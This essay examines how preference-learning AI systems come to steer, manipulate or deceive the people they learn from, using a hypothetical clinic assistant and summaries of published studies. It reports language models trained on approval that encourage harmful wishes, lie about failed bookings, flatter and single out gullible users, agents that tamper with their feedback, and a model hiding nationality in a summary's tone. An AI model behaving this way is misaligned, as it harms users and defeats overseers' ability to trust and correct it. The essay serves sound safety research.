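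An assistant can learn to steer the answers it receives without anyone intending it and without any plan to deceive. Training by trial and error strengthens whatever tends to come before a high score. If the wording of the assistant's questions varies during training, slanted versions will gradually replace the others.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give a way to spot such gains before anyone builds the system. They draw an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly affects. A system can have a control incentive on a factor, meaning a reason to change it, only if a chain of arrows leads from the system's decision through that factor to its score. For example, a lecturer who wants good test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online can have a control incentive on attendance, which her decision affects and which affects the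 results, but not on student illness, which her decision doesn't affect. At the clinic, a chain leads from the assistant's question through the manager's answer and then w to the score. The chain shows only that an incentive is possible. The incentive's size depends on details such as how much the question's wording changes the answers.

The clinic has little record of what the manager values apart from her answers, so in practice the assistant learns her values from those answers and the clinic scores the assistant's lists against the same answers. An assistance game with a fixed goal assumes instead that the lists are scored by what she valued all along. Under that scoring, a distorted answer would produce worse lists and lower the assistant's score.

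### A child who chooses which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn their goal while pursuing it. In its example, a child is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor, asks one parent, and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal, so the child's reward is 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". Whether the child is learning a goal or choosing one depends on what the parents would say.

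| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with either career equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Either career, independently of each other | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother "banker", the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A learning process is riggable if the system's actions can change, on average, which goal it ends up with, and unriggable otherwise. Being uninfluenceable is a stricter condition than being unriggable. It requires that facts outside the system's control determine the goal and that asking only reveals those facts.

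The middle row of the table meets the condition on averages but not the stricter one. Suppose the mother happens to favour banking and the father medicine. A child will become certain that banking is right if they ask her, or that medicine is right if they ask him. No fact about the family could make both conclusions correct, so the choice of parent determines the career.

A learning process can be fair on average and still allow serious manipulation. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays White or Black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the goals, so that it succeeds by losing. A win for White and a win for Black are each still the goal half the time, which makes the process unriggable, but the program gains by swapping because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

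In the clinic example, the assistant's average w is 0.50 before it asks about A and B. Its response model gives a 39% chance of "A", which would raise the average to 0.72, and a 61% chance of "B", which would lower it to 0.36. Weighted by their chances, the two results still come to 0.50. If w is fixed and the response model is right, the expected average after any question equals the average before it, so the assistant can expect to learn from asking but not to push the average in a direction it chooses. Now suppose that dwelling on B's nine weeks raises the chance of "B" to 80%, and the assistant updates as if the wording had been neutral. The expected average then falls to 0.43. The process is riggable because the assistant can lower the expected average through its choice of words.

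A system may rig its learning process even when doing so lowers its score on every goal it might have. Suppose the child loses one point by asking the mother. Asking the father is then better whether the child's goal is to be a banker (10 points against 9) or a doctor (1 against 0). The child in the last row of the table still asks the mother, because scoring 9 as a banker beats scoring 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that when the learning process is unriggable, the best policy never incurs this kind of certain loss.

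However, a process that can't be influenced can still be wrong. If the clinic set w from the last digit of its telephone number, no question could influence the result, but the result would be worthless.

### Pointless questions and refusals to ask

The researchers then trained agents on a small grid. Money lies one step from the start in one direction and a stethoscope one step in the other. The father stands one step away and the mother two. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and every move costs 0.1. An agent that reaches either object without asking anyone gets the average of the banker's reward and the doctor's.

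The ordinary agent's goal depends on the answers it has heard. The goal of a comparison agent, which the researchers call counterfactual, is fixed as whatever the mother would say if the agent went to her. The researchers also used the mother's answer as the true goal when they scored both agents.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Its score by its own goal | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
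|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either career, independently | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When the mother is sure to say "banker", the ordinary agent wastes four moves going to hear it. It can already predict her answer, but its learning rule uses only answers it has received.

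When both parents are sure to say "doctor", the agent avoids them. If it asked the father and then fetched the stethoscope, it would score 0.7. If it doesn't ask, it still gives banking half the weight in its scoring, so it scores 4.9 for taking the money. In an ordinary decision problem, hearing an answer can't lower the expected result, because the system can always ignore it. Here the answer changes how the agent scores its actions, so hearing it can lower the agent's score. A clinic would have trouble telling whether an assistant was avoiding questions for this reason or to save the manager's time.

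In the last row, the agent asks the father because he is nearer. Measured by its own goal, it does slightly better than the counterfactual agent. But when the parents disagree, it pursues the wrong career, which halves its true score. A developer who saw only the agents' own scores would wrongly pick this agent over the counterfactual one.

### Fixing the goal in advance

The counterfactual remedy can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose a system must pursue whatever goal someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. It can't influence that goal. If it must instead pursue whatever goal the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. Armstrong and colleagues propose a third version, in which the system pursues the goal someone would have written by then if nobody had switched the system on. The system can still write its own message, but that message provides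 no evidence about what the person would have written.

Formally, the designer picks a default policy, and the correct goal is the one the system would have learned by following it. On the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother, which made her answer correct by definition. The true scores in the table are therefore less impressive than they look. They show that the remedy works once someone has chosen the right parent, but not how to make that choice.

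At the clinic, the default might be the answer the manager would have given on 1 March to one neutrally worded question about A and B if the assistant had never been installed. Someone would have to define in advance what counts as asking, who counts as the manager and which wording is neutral. The assistant would also have to estimate an answer that she may never give. After she has spent months answering its questions, her replies are weaker evidence of what she would have said if it had never asked them. The clinic could record her answers before switching the assistant on, but if she had never considered the trade-off, those answers may themselves be constructed preferences.

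The remedy also conflicts with one reason to restrict deployment, which is to correct the system as problems appear. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any learning process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable, because the system can influence the modifications. But if nobody can modify the process, it keeps its designers' initial mistakes.

### When people change their minds

The parents on the grid never change their views, but Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model people whose views can change. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system acts, the world moves to a new state and the system receives a reward. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds the person's outlook to the things that can change at each step. An outlook covers anything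 that affects how someone judges an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Because people with different outlooks may judge the same action differently, the designer has to decide which outlook to use for scoring actions.

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy content or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want the content, so the first showing scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further showing at +100.

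If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment, the total score from repeated showings is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. Over three steps or more, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him and keep him converted, even though he objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise long-run clicks in effect use this rule, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

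Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences removes this gain. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system arrived, the same rule rewards showing him the content indefinitely. If he later lost interest by chance, the system would gain by drawing him back in, because the rule would still use his initial preferences. Measuring his preferences again may not help, because Bob would ask for more of the same content.

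A system rewarded for satisfying people's initial preferences can even gain by pushing people away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate being one. An assistant that tries to satisfy his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write, however miserable he became.

The clinic could run into either problem. If the assistant's reminders about waiting times move the manager's w from 0.7 to 0.4, scoring the assistant by her current preferences rewards the shift whenever it makes the lists easier to get right. But if she changes her mind for a good reason, such as learning that several long-waiting patients became seriously ill, an assistant that goes by her answers from March would keep ranking patients by preferences she no longer holds.

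The numbers alone can't show whether influence is wrong. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can also describe influence that seems desirable. If the system were encouraging a child who hated piano practice at first and later loved it, many parents would approve, even though the numbers would still be −100 and +100.

Having the system plan over a shorter period helps only sometimes. Suppose slanted reminders annoy the clinic's manager enough to lower her ratings by 5 points a day for 20 working days, after which she favours waiting time and rates the lists 3 points a day higher than she did before the reminders. Recovering the 100 lost points takes another 34 working days, so training that counts one month of ratings would discourage the reminders, but training that counts a year would encourage them. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple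 cases in which a person has two possible outlooks and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the long-run average score is higher after the change, a system scored by current preferences will cause the change whenever it plans far enough ahead.

Clickbait is the opposite case, because it gets a click today but loses the user's trust later. A system would choose it if it planned only one step ahead, but not if it planned further. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning periods. They compare eight scoring rules and find that each can either reward unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful.

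### A possible gain from predictable people

A system may also gain if people become easier to predict. Carey and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that reinforcement learning on social media changes you "in a way that makes you more predictable", so that it can send you things you will click on. Extending his point from clicks to preference elicitation, as the following argument does, is an inference rather than an experimental result.

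Suppose developers reward the assistant for confidence, for example by giving it points for narrowing the range of w. The expected information gain from the question about A and B depends on b, the manager's consistency. With the usual three candidates for w, the gain is 0.20 bits at b = 0.5, 0.47 bits at b = 1 and 0.73 bits at b = 2. The assistant therefore gets more points, on average, from a manager who answers more consistently.

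The assistant could make her more consistent by explaining the scores clearly, which would help everyone. It could also encourage her to follow one simple rule (such as always putting the more urgent patient first) by asking about cases where the rule is easy to apply and repeating it back to her. If she stopped thinking about postponed patients, her answers would fit the formula better and the assistant's confidence would rise. Testing its predictions on new cases might not reveal the problem, because she would now choose as predicted.

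A program that picks questions by information gain assumes that w and b are fixed, so it can't plan to change them. The incentive to steer answers appears when developers train the whole system on the confidence it actually reaches, because training can then reinforce an effect on the manager that the system's own model of her leaves out. That effect would also have to last long enough to influence her later answers.

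### Simulated recommender systems

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences drifted towards the preferences they expected the system to satisfy. They made users with certain preferences choose more predictably, so that a recommender could get more engagement from users who shifted towards those preferences. One recommender learned to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise long-run engagement.

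| How the researchers valued users' choices | Trained on immediate engagement | Trained on long-run engagement |
|---|---|---|
| By preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| By the preferences users would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

Training the recommender on long-term engagement raised engagement by about a third and drove users' preferences into one small region. Judged by the users' original preferences, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. The recommender trained on immediate engagement shifted preferences in the same direction, though less strongly.

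The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would increase the system's reward, and they say that not every real setting is like this. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find a manipulative strategy when one exists. The system was rewarded for engagement, so the experiment supports the argument about predictability but does not test a reward for confidence. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs on real platforms.

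Some simulations assume more than others. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) rewarded recommenders directly for shifting simulated users' political beliefs. Sparr was examining deliberate misuse and doesn't claim that anyone is doing this. Sparr also describes earlier work by Evans and Kasirzadeh, in which a simple recommender learned to polarise simulated users as a by-product. Those simulated users became more polarised after seeing opposing views, an effect another study had reported in real social media users.

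### Language models trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of engagement. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose earlier training had made it behave safely in nearly all of the test conversations. Other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, training made well-rated behaviour more likely and badly rated behaviour less likely.

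| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
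| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

Much of this behaviour is flattery or concealment, which gets the system a better answer without changing what the user wants. The cases closest to steering are talking a traveller out of a trip and persuading a hesitant user to try something harmful. The researchers call the advice setting unrealistic because its simulated users have a good experience whenever they choose the harmful action.

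In the therapy setting, the researchers then had only 2% of users reward harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from background details, such as signs that they were gullible, and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. This happened even when the details didn't mention gullibility. Suppose an assistant served fifty equally busy clinics, and the manager of one approved everything. If the assistant misbehaved in 90% of its conversations at that clinic and in none elsewhere, its average rate across all fifty would be only 1.8%.

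Standard safety tests also failed to detect the change. The trained models often scored no worse than before training on tests for flattery and toxic language, and there was no difference when 2% of users were vulnerable. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data.

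Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about the failed booking and ended up steering users away from booking. A clinic that filtered out false statements could likewise end up with an assistant that misleads by giving accurate but selective explanations.

When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning first, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model produces its answer, so this result can't settle whether the model intended to manipulate anyone. But searching for stated bad intentions is a poor safeguard, since the reasoning given for these harmful replies sounded well-meaning.

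Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards. Training over conversations of up to ten turns produced no more harm than training over one or two. The researchers attribute this to unstable training, but they still did not observe the long-run strategy from Bob's case, in which a system accepts early losses to change someone's preferences.

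Later work on related problems includes *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which studies language models that compete for audiences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines the preference models that often stand in for human raters during training. Features such as flattery, padding and vagueness had an average correlation of +0.36 with these models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. A system can therefore gain from flattery even when the people it serves slightly dislike being flattered. In that case the system is exploiting an error in the value model, and people's preferences need not change.

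Users can also influence the system. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can spread false information through a model's answers to everyone. If fifty clinics shared one assistant, a manager at one clinic who rated lists dishonestly could affect the other forty-nine.

### Evidence from real people and deployed systems

None of the simulations shows how real people would respond. Williams and colleagues did not use real users because repeated deployment and retraining would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They point instead to another 2024 study, by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead human evaluators into giving incorrect feedback on factual and coding questions. This is evidence that training can produce answers that mislead people, though it concerns what evaluators believed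 to be correct, not what they wanted.

The best-documented effects in deployed systems are clickbait and sycophancy, in which a model flatters users or agrees with them too readily. Carroll and colleagues describe both as documented cases of undesirable influence that are consistent with their theory. *LLM Hypnosis* cites a 2025 disclosure by OpenAI as evidence that learning from user feedback can carry a risk of sycophancy. But a model can be sycophantic for other reasons, and Williams and colleagues note that it was still unclear how much sycophancy came from training on feedback and how much was already present after the model's initial training on text.

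Sycophancy and clickbait can work without changing what people want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that personalised systems might go further and gradually move users towards preferences that are commercially or politically valuable. It does not measure this effect in a deployed system.

To show that a deployed system steers the answers it receives, researchers would need to compare similar groups of people who used two versions of it, one trained with a reward for shifting people's answers and one trained without. The lasting shift would have to be larger in the first group. Otherwise it could be an accidental effect of being asked, and changing the reward might not prevent it.

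## How can a system ask without steering?

Fixing the goal in advance removes the assistant's reward for slanted questions, but someone still has to define it. Developers can also shorten the assistant's planning, score it by other preferences, cap its influence, or change how it asks questions.

### Shorter planning horizons

No planning horizon, meaning how far ahead training counts rewards, is safe for every kind of influence. Shortening it removes the gain from slow influence, such as months of slanted reminders, but not from clickbait, whose harm comes later. Carroll and colleagues add that a short horizon limits which kinds of influence a system can discover, because training that counts rewards only five steps ahead can't reward a ten-step plan.

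A short horizon also discourages useful questions, since the answers may help only with later lists. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short horizon but adds a reviewer's forecast to the score. At the clinic, a reviewer would read each proposed question before the manager saw it and judge how fair and useful it looked. The assistant would learn to ask questions the reviewer expected to help, and the later scores of its lists would not affect how it asked.

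In one of their experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then earned points for code that passed them. Two versions of the model learned from the same scores. When training rewarded the total score, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so its code scored well but did badly on a separate set of good tests. When training rewarded each step only for its own score, the model earned fewer points but wrote better code. The clinic's assistant is in a similar position to the model, because its questions help set the standard for its own lists.

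The method fails if the reviewer's approval depends on results. In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications with the applicant's nationality removed, then accepted or rejected them. Ordinary training taught it to encode the nationality in the summary's tone, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully. MONA prevented this when another model judged the summary itself. The encoding returned when the researchers based approval on the loan decision that a frozen model reached from the summary. A clinic would run the same risk if its reviewer looked up which earlier questions had led to well-rated lists.

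MONA can't stop an individual question from misleading the reviewer or flattering the manager. It also prevents a system from learning good strategies that reviewers don't understand. This may be a small loss at the clinic, because if nobody can see the point of a question, it probably isn't worth the manager's time.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the system take one action but learn from feedback on another, which it draws independently. Suppose a flattering message makes the manager add two points to anything she rates that morning. Normally, she would rate the flattering message itself, and it would get those points. With decoupling, the assistant sends the flattering message but asks her to rate a separately chosen one, which may be plain. On average, the extra points raise the ratings of flattering and plain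 messages equally, so they don't train the assistant to flatter.

The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world, where agents could collect apples or move the blocks that recorded their feedback. An ordinary agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. An agent that learned only from immediate approval did so in 18%, and decoupling reduced this to 6%, the same rate as for an agent whose feedback was out of reach. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Penalising tampering directly didn't work, as an agent trained against a tampering detector learned to nudge the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes.

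The proof behind decoupling assumes that tampering changes the feedback on every option by the same amount, but a preference shift changes it by different amounts. If slanted reminders lower the manager's w from 0.7 to 0.4, she values request A 1.5 points less and request B 1.5 points more. Decoupling can therefore correct for a better mood that raises all her ratings equally, but not for a change in what she wants.

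### Which preferences should count?

A shorter horizon still leaves open which preferences to use for scoring when the manager's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues compared eight scoring rules, which they call notions of alignment, and none avoids both unwanted influence and excessive caution. The table applies these rules to the clinic.

| What the score reflects | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
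| Her preferences at each moment | The assistant gains by shifting w to a value that makes lists easier |
| Her preferences at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so the assistant has even more freedom to change her |
| Her preferences at the start | The assistant holds her to views she has good reason to drop, and may still push her away from them |
| The preferences she would have developed without the assistant | The assistant has no reason to help her reach better views than she would have reached alone |
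| Her preferences at each moment, provided the assistant leaves their course unchanged | Almost any informative question might break the condition |
| Her preferences now, for the next step only | Quick, clickbait-like influence still pays, and the assistant can't plan |
| One set of preferences that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and pursuing it can still move her away from it |
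| Every set of preferences she could come to have | Often only doing nothing is acceptable |

The last rule, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, goes furthest to avoid harm. It accepts a policy only if, under every outlook the person could reach, the policy is at least as good as having no assistant. From the accepted policies, it picks one that no other beats under some outlooks without being worse under others.

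Suppose the manager could end up with a w of 0.7 or 0.4, and the receptionist would put B ahead of A if there were no assistant. Putting A first gains 1 point at w = 0.7 but loses 2 at w = 0.4, so ParetoUD would reject that change if it were the only one. It would also reject moving B ahead if the receptionist would have put A first. The assistant could still fix plain errors, such as booking an interpreter's patient on a Tuesday, but it would have trouble helping with any pair whose order depends on w. The rule also blocks any change that does worse under even one outlook the assistant could produce in the manager, however unreasonable that outlook is.

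If no action passes the test, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count when someone changes. Their examples are very simple and assume that designers know how preferences respond to the system. Real designers face an even harder choice because they lack that knowledge.

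### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence people and propose limiting how much. The designer picks a reference policy, which describes what would happen to people's preferences under some acceptable alternative to the system. At each point in time, the designer measures the distance between people's average preferences with the system and under the reference. The sum of these distances must stay within one limit, and each distance must stay within another.

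If w is the only preference that matters, the distance each week is the difference between two averages. Suppose w starts at 0.70 and falls by 0.02 a week with the assistant, reaching 0.50 after ten weeks. Suppose also that the budget is 0.6 and the distance in any one week is limited to 0.10. Whether the assistant stays within both limits depends on the reference policy.

| Reference policy | Average w after ten weeks under the reference | Largest gap | Sum of the gaps | Verdict |
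|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant, and w stays put | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.10 | Breaks both limits |
| An assistant that asks balanced questions, and w falls by 0.01 a week | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.55 | Just acceptable |
| A colleague who explains the waiting list, and w falls by 0.02 a week | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | No influence at all |

The assistant behaves identically in all three rows. Kanwal and Tran say the right reference depends on the setting, and suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. But a clinic that wanted its assistant approved could choose the colleague as the reference, a critic could choose no assistant, and neither choice would be obviously wrong. Estimating w under any of these references also requires either having other managers work under that reference or guessing what would have happened.

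The measure has some odd consequences. Because it uses averages, it would register no influence if an assistant moved half of all managers from 0.7 to 0.9 and the other half from 0.7 to 0.5. A gap also counts the same in either direction, so preventing a change the manager would otherwise have made would use up some of the assistant's budget. Gaps add up from week to week, so a shift of 0.05 in the first week that stays constant uses up a budget of 0.6 after twelve weeks.

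Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control the speed of change, but their formula caps the distance from the reference instead. With a limit of 0.10, a jump of 0.10 in one week is allowed, while a drift of 0.01 a week breaks the limit in week eleven. To control speed, the designer would have to cap how much the distance can grow each week.

The budget is one of five constraints in Kanwal and Tran's proposal. Another forbids a system from increasing factual errors that affect people's preferences. This constraint would apply to the explanation that left the manager unaware that A's patient also faced another week's wait, however small the resulting change in w. Kanwal and Tran let others choose the reference, the measure of distance and the size of the limits, and they haven't tested the proposal in an experiment.

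### Asking people how they may be changed

A budget treats a shift the manager welcomes the same as one she would resent. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, make this objection to earlier methods, including one that treated the shifts produced by random recommendations as natural. They argue that a system has to learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recipe service that slowly got him to like mushrooms would change his preferences a great deal, and he would welcome the change. Similarly, a clinic manager who knows that she gives way to whoever complains loudest might want help paying more attention to quiet patients.

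People can also have preferences about how their preferences change, which Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences. The manager may be happy to change her mind after reading the waiting-time figures but not after a month of selective reminders. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position or tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to decide for themselves. Many asked for neutrality, but they disagreed about which way existing systems lean. The designer of a neutral assistant therefore still has to decide what neutral means.

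Ashton and Franklin propose asking for consent before a recommendation changes someone's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. The assistant might tell the manager that next month's questions often mention waiting times, that other managers who answered them came to care more about waiting, and that she can decline them. The clinic can give this warning honestly only if it has already measured the effect.

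The consent question can steer her too. She may agree if the assistant says other managers "learned how long people wait" but refuse if it says they "were swayed". She may also have no view until it asks, or give a different answer after a month of use. In the study by Kim and colleagues, preferences about being asked became more definite with experience.

Ashton and Franklin believe meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they concede that a system could change a person's meta-preferences first and then shift her other preferences with her permission. They don't know how easy this would be. Asking about higher and higher levels of preference wouldn't solve the problem, because each answer would depend on another question.

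The clinic could at least have someone other than the assistant ask the question. Before installation, a colleague could ask the manager, using two different wordings, which kinds of influence she would accept, and write down the limits she gives both times. She could revise them later with the colleague, but the assistant could not raise the subject. This doesn't reveal what she would want free of all influence, but it prevents the assistant from getting permission by choosing how to ask for it. Her written limits shouldn't automatically take priority in every conflict, since Franklin and colleagues warn against letting a weak meta-preference override a strong ordinary one.

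### Changing how the system asks

Balanced wording gives the same facts about each option in the same form. "A has urgency 8 and has waited three weeks. B has urgency 4 and has waited nine. Who should go first?" is better than a question that describes only B's wait. The clinic can also randomise which patient appears on the left and which question comes first. This stops the assistant from always using the order that suits it, provided the assistant doesn't control the randomisation. Randomising doesn't remove the effect of order, though. If 55% choose urgency in one order and 65% in the other, an even mix gives 60%, which is no closer to what people would have said if order had no effect.

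A busy manager may press an "I have no view" button just to save time. Repeating questions can show that her answers vary, but not why. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studied kidney-allocation choices over several days, concludes that researchers need more than the choices to explain why people changed, such as participants' own descriptions of their reasons. It also predicts larger changes over longer periods, so repeating questions within a week could miss a slow shift. At the clinic, the manager could explain a reversal to a colleague instead of the assistant, whose questions could influence how she describes her reasons.

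Another safeguard is to separate the component that asks from the one that ranks, so that the ranking component has no incentive to favor a particular answer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) shows how this can fail. One language model asked a simulated shopper a single question about two products, and a second model, which was not told which product had a sponsor, recommended one. When the first model was told to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's, the second recommended the sponsored product in 70% of 40 cases, up from 40% with neutral questions. The shopper ended up worse off than with neutral questions in 12 cases and better off in none.

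A question can steer people by leaving out the feature they care about most. For example, a shopping assistant is comparing two pairs of headphones with the same battery life. Product B is very comfortable, while product A is much better on another feature. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. One shopper gives the omitted feature 68% of the weight, comfort 22% and battery life 10%. Another gives comfort 68% and the omitted feature 22%. Both truthfully answer "comfort" and get product B, though the first shopper would have been much better off with A. The clinic's assistant could steer in the same way by asking whether waiting time matters more than the patient's distance from the clinic, without ever mentioning urgency.

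Checking whether the recommendation fits the answer doesn't reveal the problem. In Li's test, a model acting as judge found the two consistent in all 20 slanted cases it examined. A separate check of whether the question covered the main trade-off flagged all 20. The clinic could therefore list every feature that differs among the waiting requests and check that the assistant's questions cover each one over time.

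The harmful version in Li's test followed explicit instructions, so the test doesn't show that systems slant their questions on their own. A milder version, which told the model that the platform would benefit from the sponsored product but that it should stay helpful, changed no recommendations. Separation would still offer little protection if developers trained the questioner on how the final lists scored, because the questioner could then learn to slant its questions without being told to.

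The manager could also inspect and correct the value model. Bose and colleagues recommend letting users correct inferred preferences and telling them when a response relies on inference instead of something they said. Ashton and Franklin suggest showing people the past choices behind an inferred preference, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, so they can reject it if it doesn't fit.

The quality of her correction depends on how she reacts to what she sees. If the screen shows "urgency: 72%", she may anchor on that number and accept it because she has no better figure. This is a particular risk early on, when the estimate may be as unreliable as those Chen and colleagues obtained from short histories. The clinic could have her rank a few pairs first, then show her how the assistant would have ranked them and which of her past answers led to any differences. She would then commit to her own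 ranking before seeing the assistant's, and she would be correcting decisions she understands.

### Testing for an effect of question order

Suppose 400 managers from many clinics answer two questions in a test. One is about a patient who has waited nine weeks, and the other asks whether urgency or waiting time should generally come first. The managers are randomly split into two groups of 200, and each group gets the questions in a different order. Of those who get the patient question first, 55% choose "urgency first" on the general question, compared with 65% of those who get the general question first.

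The gap is 10 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary between samples of this size, is

√(0.55 × 0.45/200 + 0.65 × 0.35/200) = 0.049

or 4.9 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 0.5 to 19.5 points. Because it excludes zero, the test gives some evidence that hearing about the patient first made managers less likely to choose urgency. The effect could be trivial or close to 20 points.

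The test compares the two orders only with each other, so it won't detect the problem if both questions make managers forget about postponed patients. It also won't detect shifts that cancel out, for example if the nine-week patient moves some managers towards waiting time and irritates as many others into choosing urgency. It can't show which order gives the truer answer, whether the managers check their lists less carefully afterwards, or whether the assistant had anything to gain.

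The test also doesn't show whether the managers' preferences have changed, since the effect may fade within hours. To find out, the clinics need a third randomly chosen group that the assistant doesn't question at all. A month later, researchers could compare how all three groups order real requests before seeing the assistant's list. Watching these decisions is better than asking everyone a final question, because managers who answered earlier might repeat their answers to stay consistent. If the groups that were questioned differ from the one that wasn't, the questions have probably had a lasting effect on their decisions, though those managers could simply be remembering waiting times better, without having changed their preferences.

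Most restricted deployments would have far fewer than 400 managers. The table uses the same 55% and 65% throughout. Its last column gives the chance that a test's interval would exclude zero if those were the true percentages.

| Managers per order | 95% interval for a 10-point gap | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −17 to 37 points | 11% |
| 200 | 0.5 to 19.5 points | 54% |
| 375 | 3 to 17 points | 80% |

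With 200 managers per order, a test would miss a real 10-point effect nearly half the time. Detecting a 5-point effect 80% of the time would take about 1,500 managers per order. A trial in fifty clinics, with 25 managers per order, would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were around 35 points.

A much smaller shift can matter to patients. If one manager's w falls from 0.62 to 0.58, B moves ahead of A, and the patient request A is for may wait another week. A clinic with only one manager can't compare two groups. It could randomise the wording of each question she answers, but the wording of one question may affect her answer to the next, and at one question a day she would need 400 working days to give as many answers as the 400 managers.

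A result of "no significant difference" from a small trial is therefore weak evidence that the questions are harmless. Before the trial, the clinic should decide how large a shift would be unacceptable, then check whether the interval excludes a shift of that size. If the interval includes it, the clinic can pool its results with those of other clinics that use the same questions, or keep the receptionist's approval in place while it collects more data.
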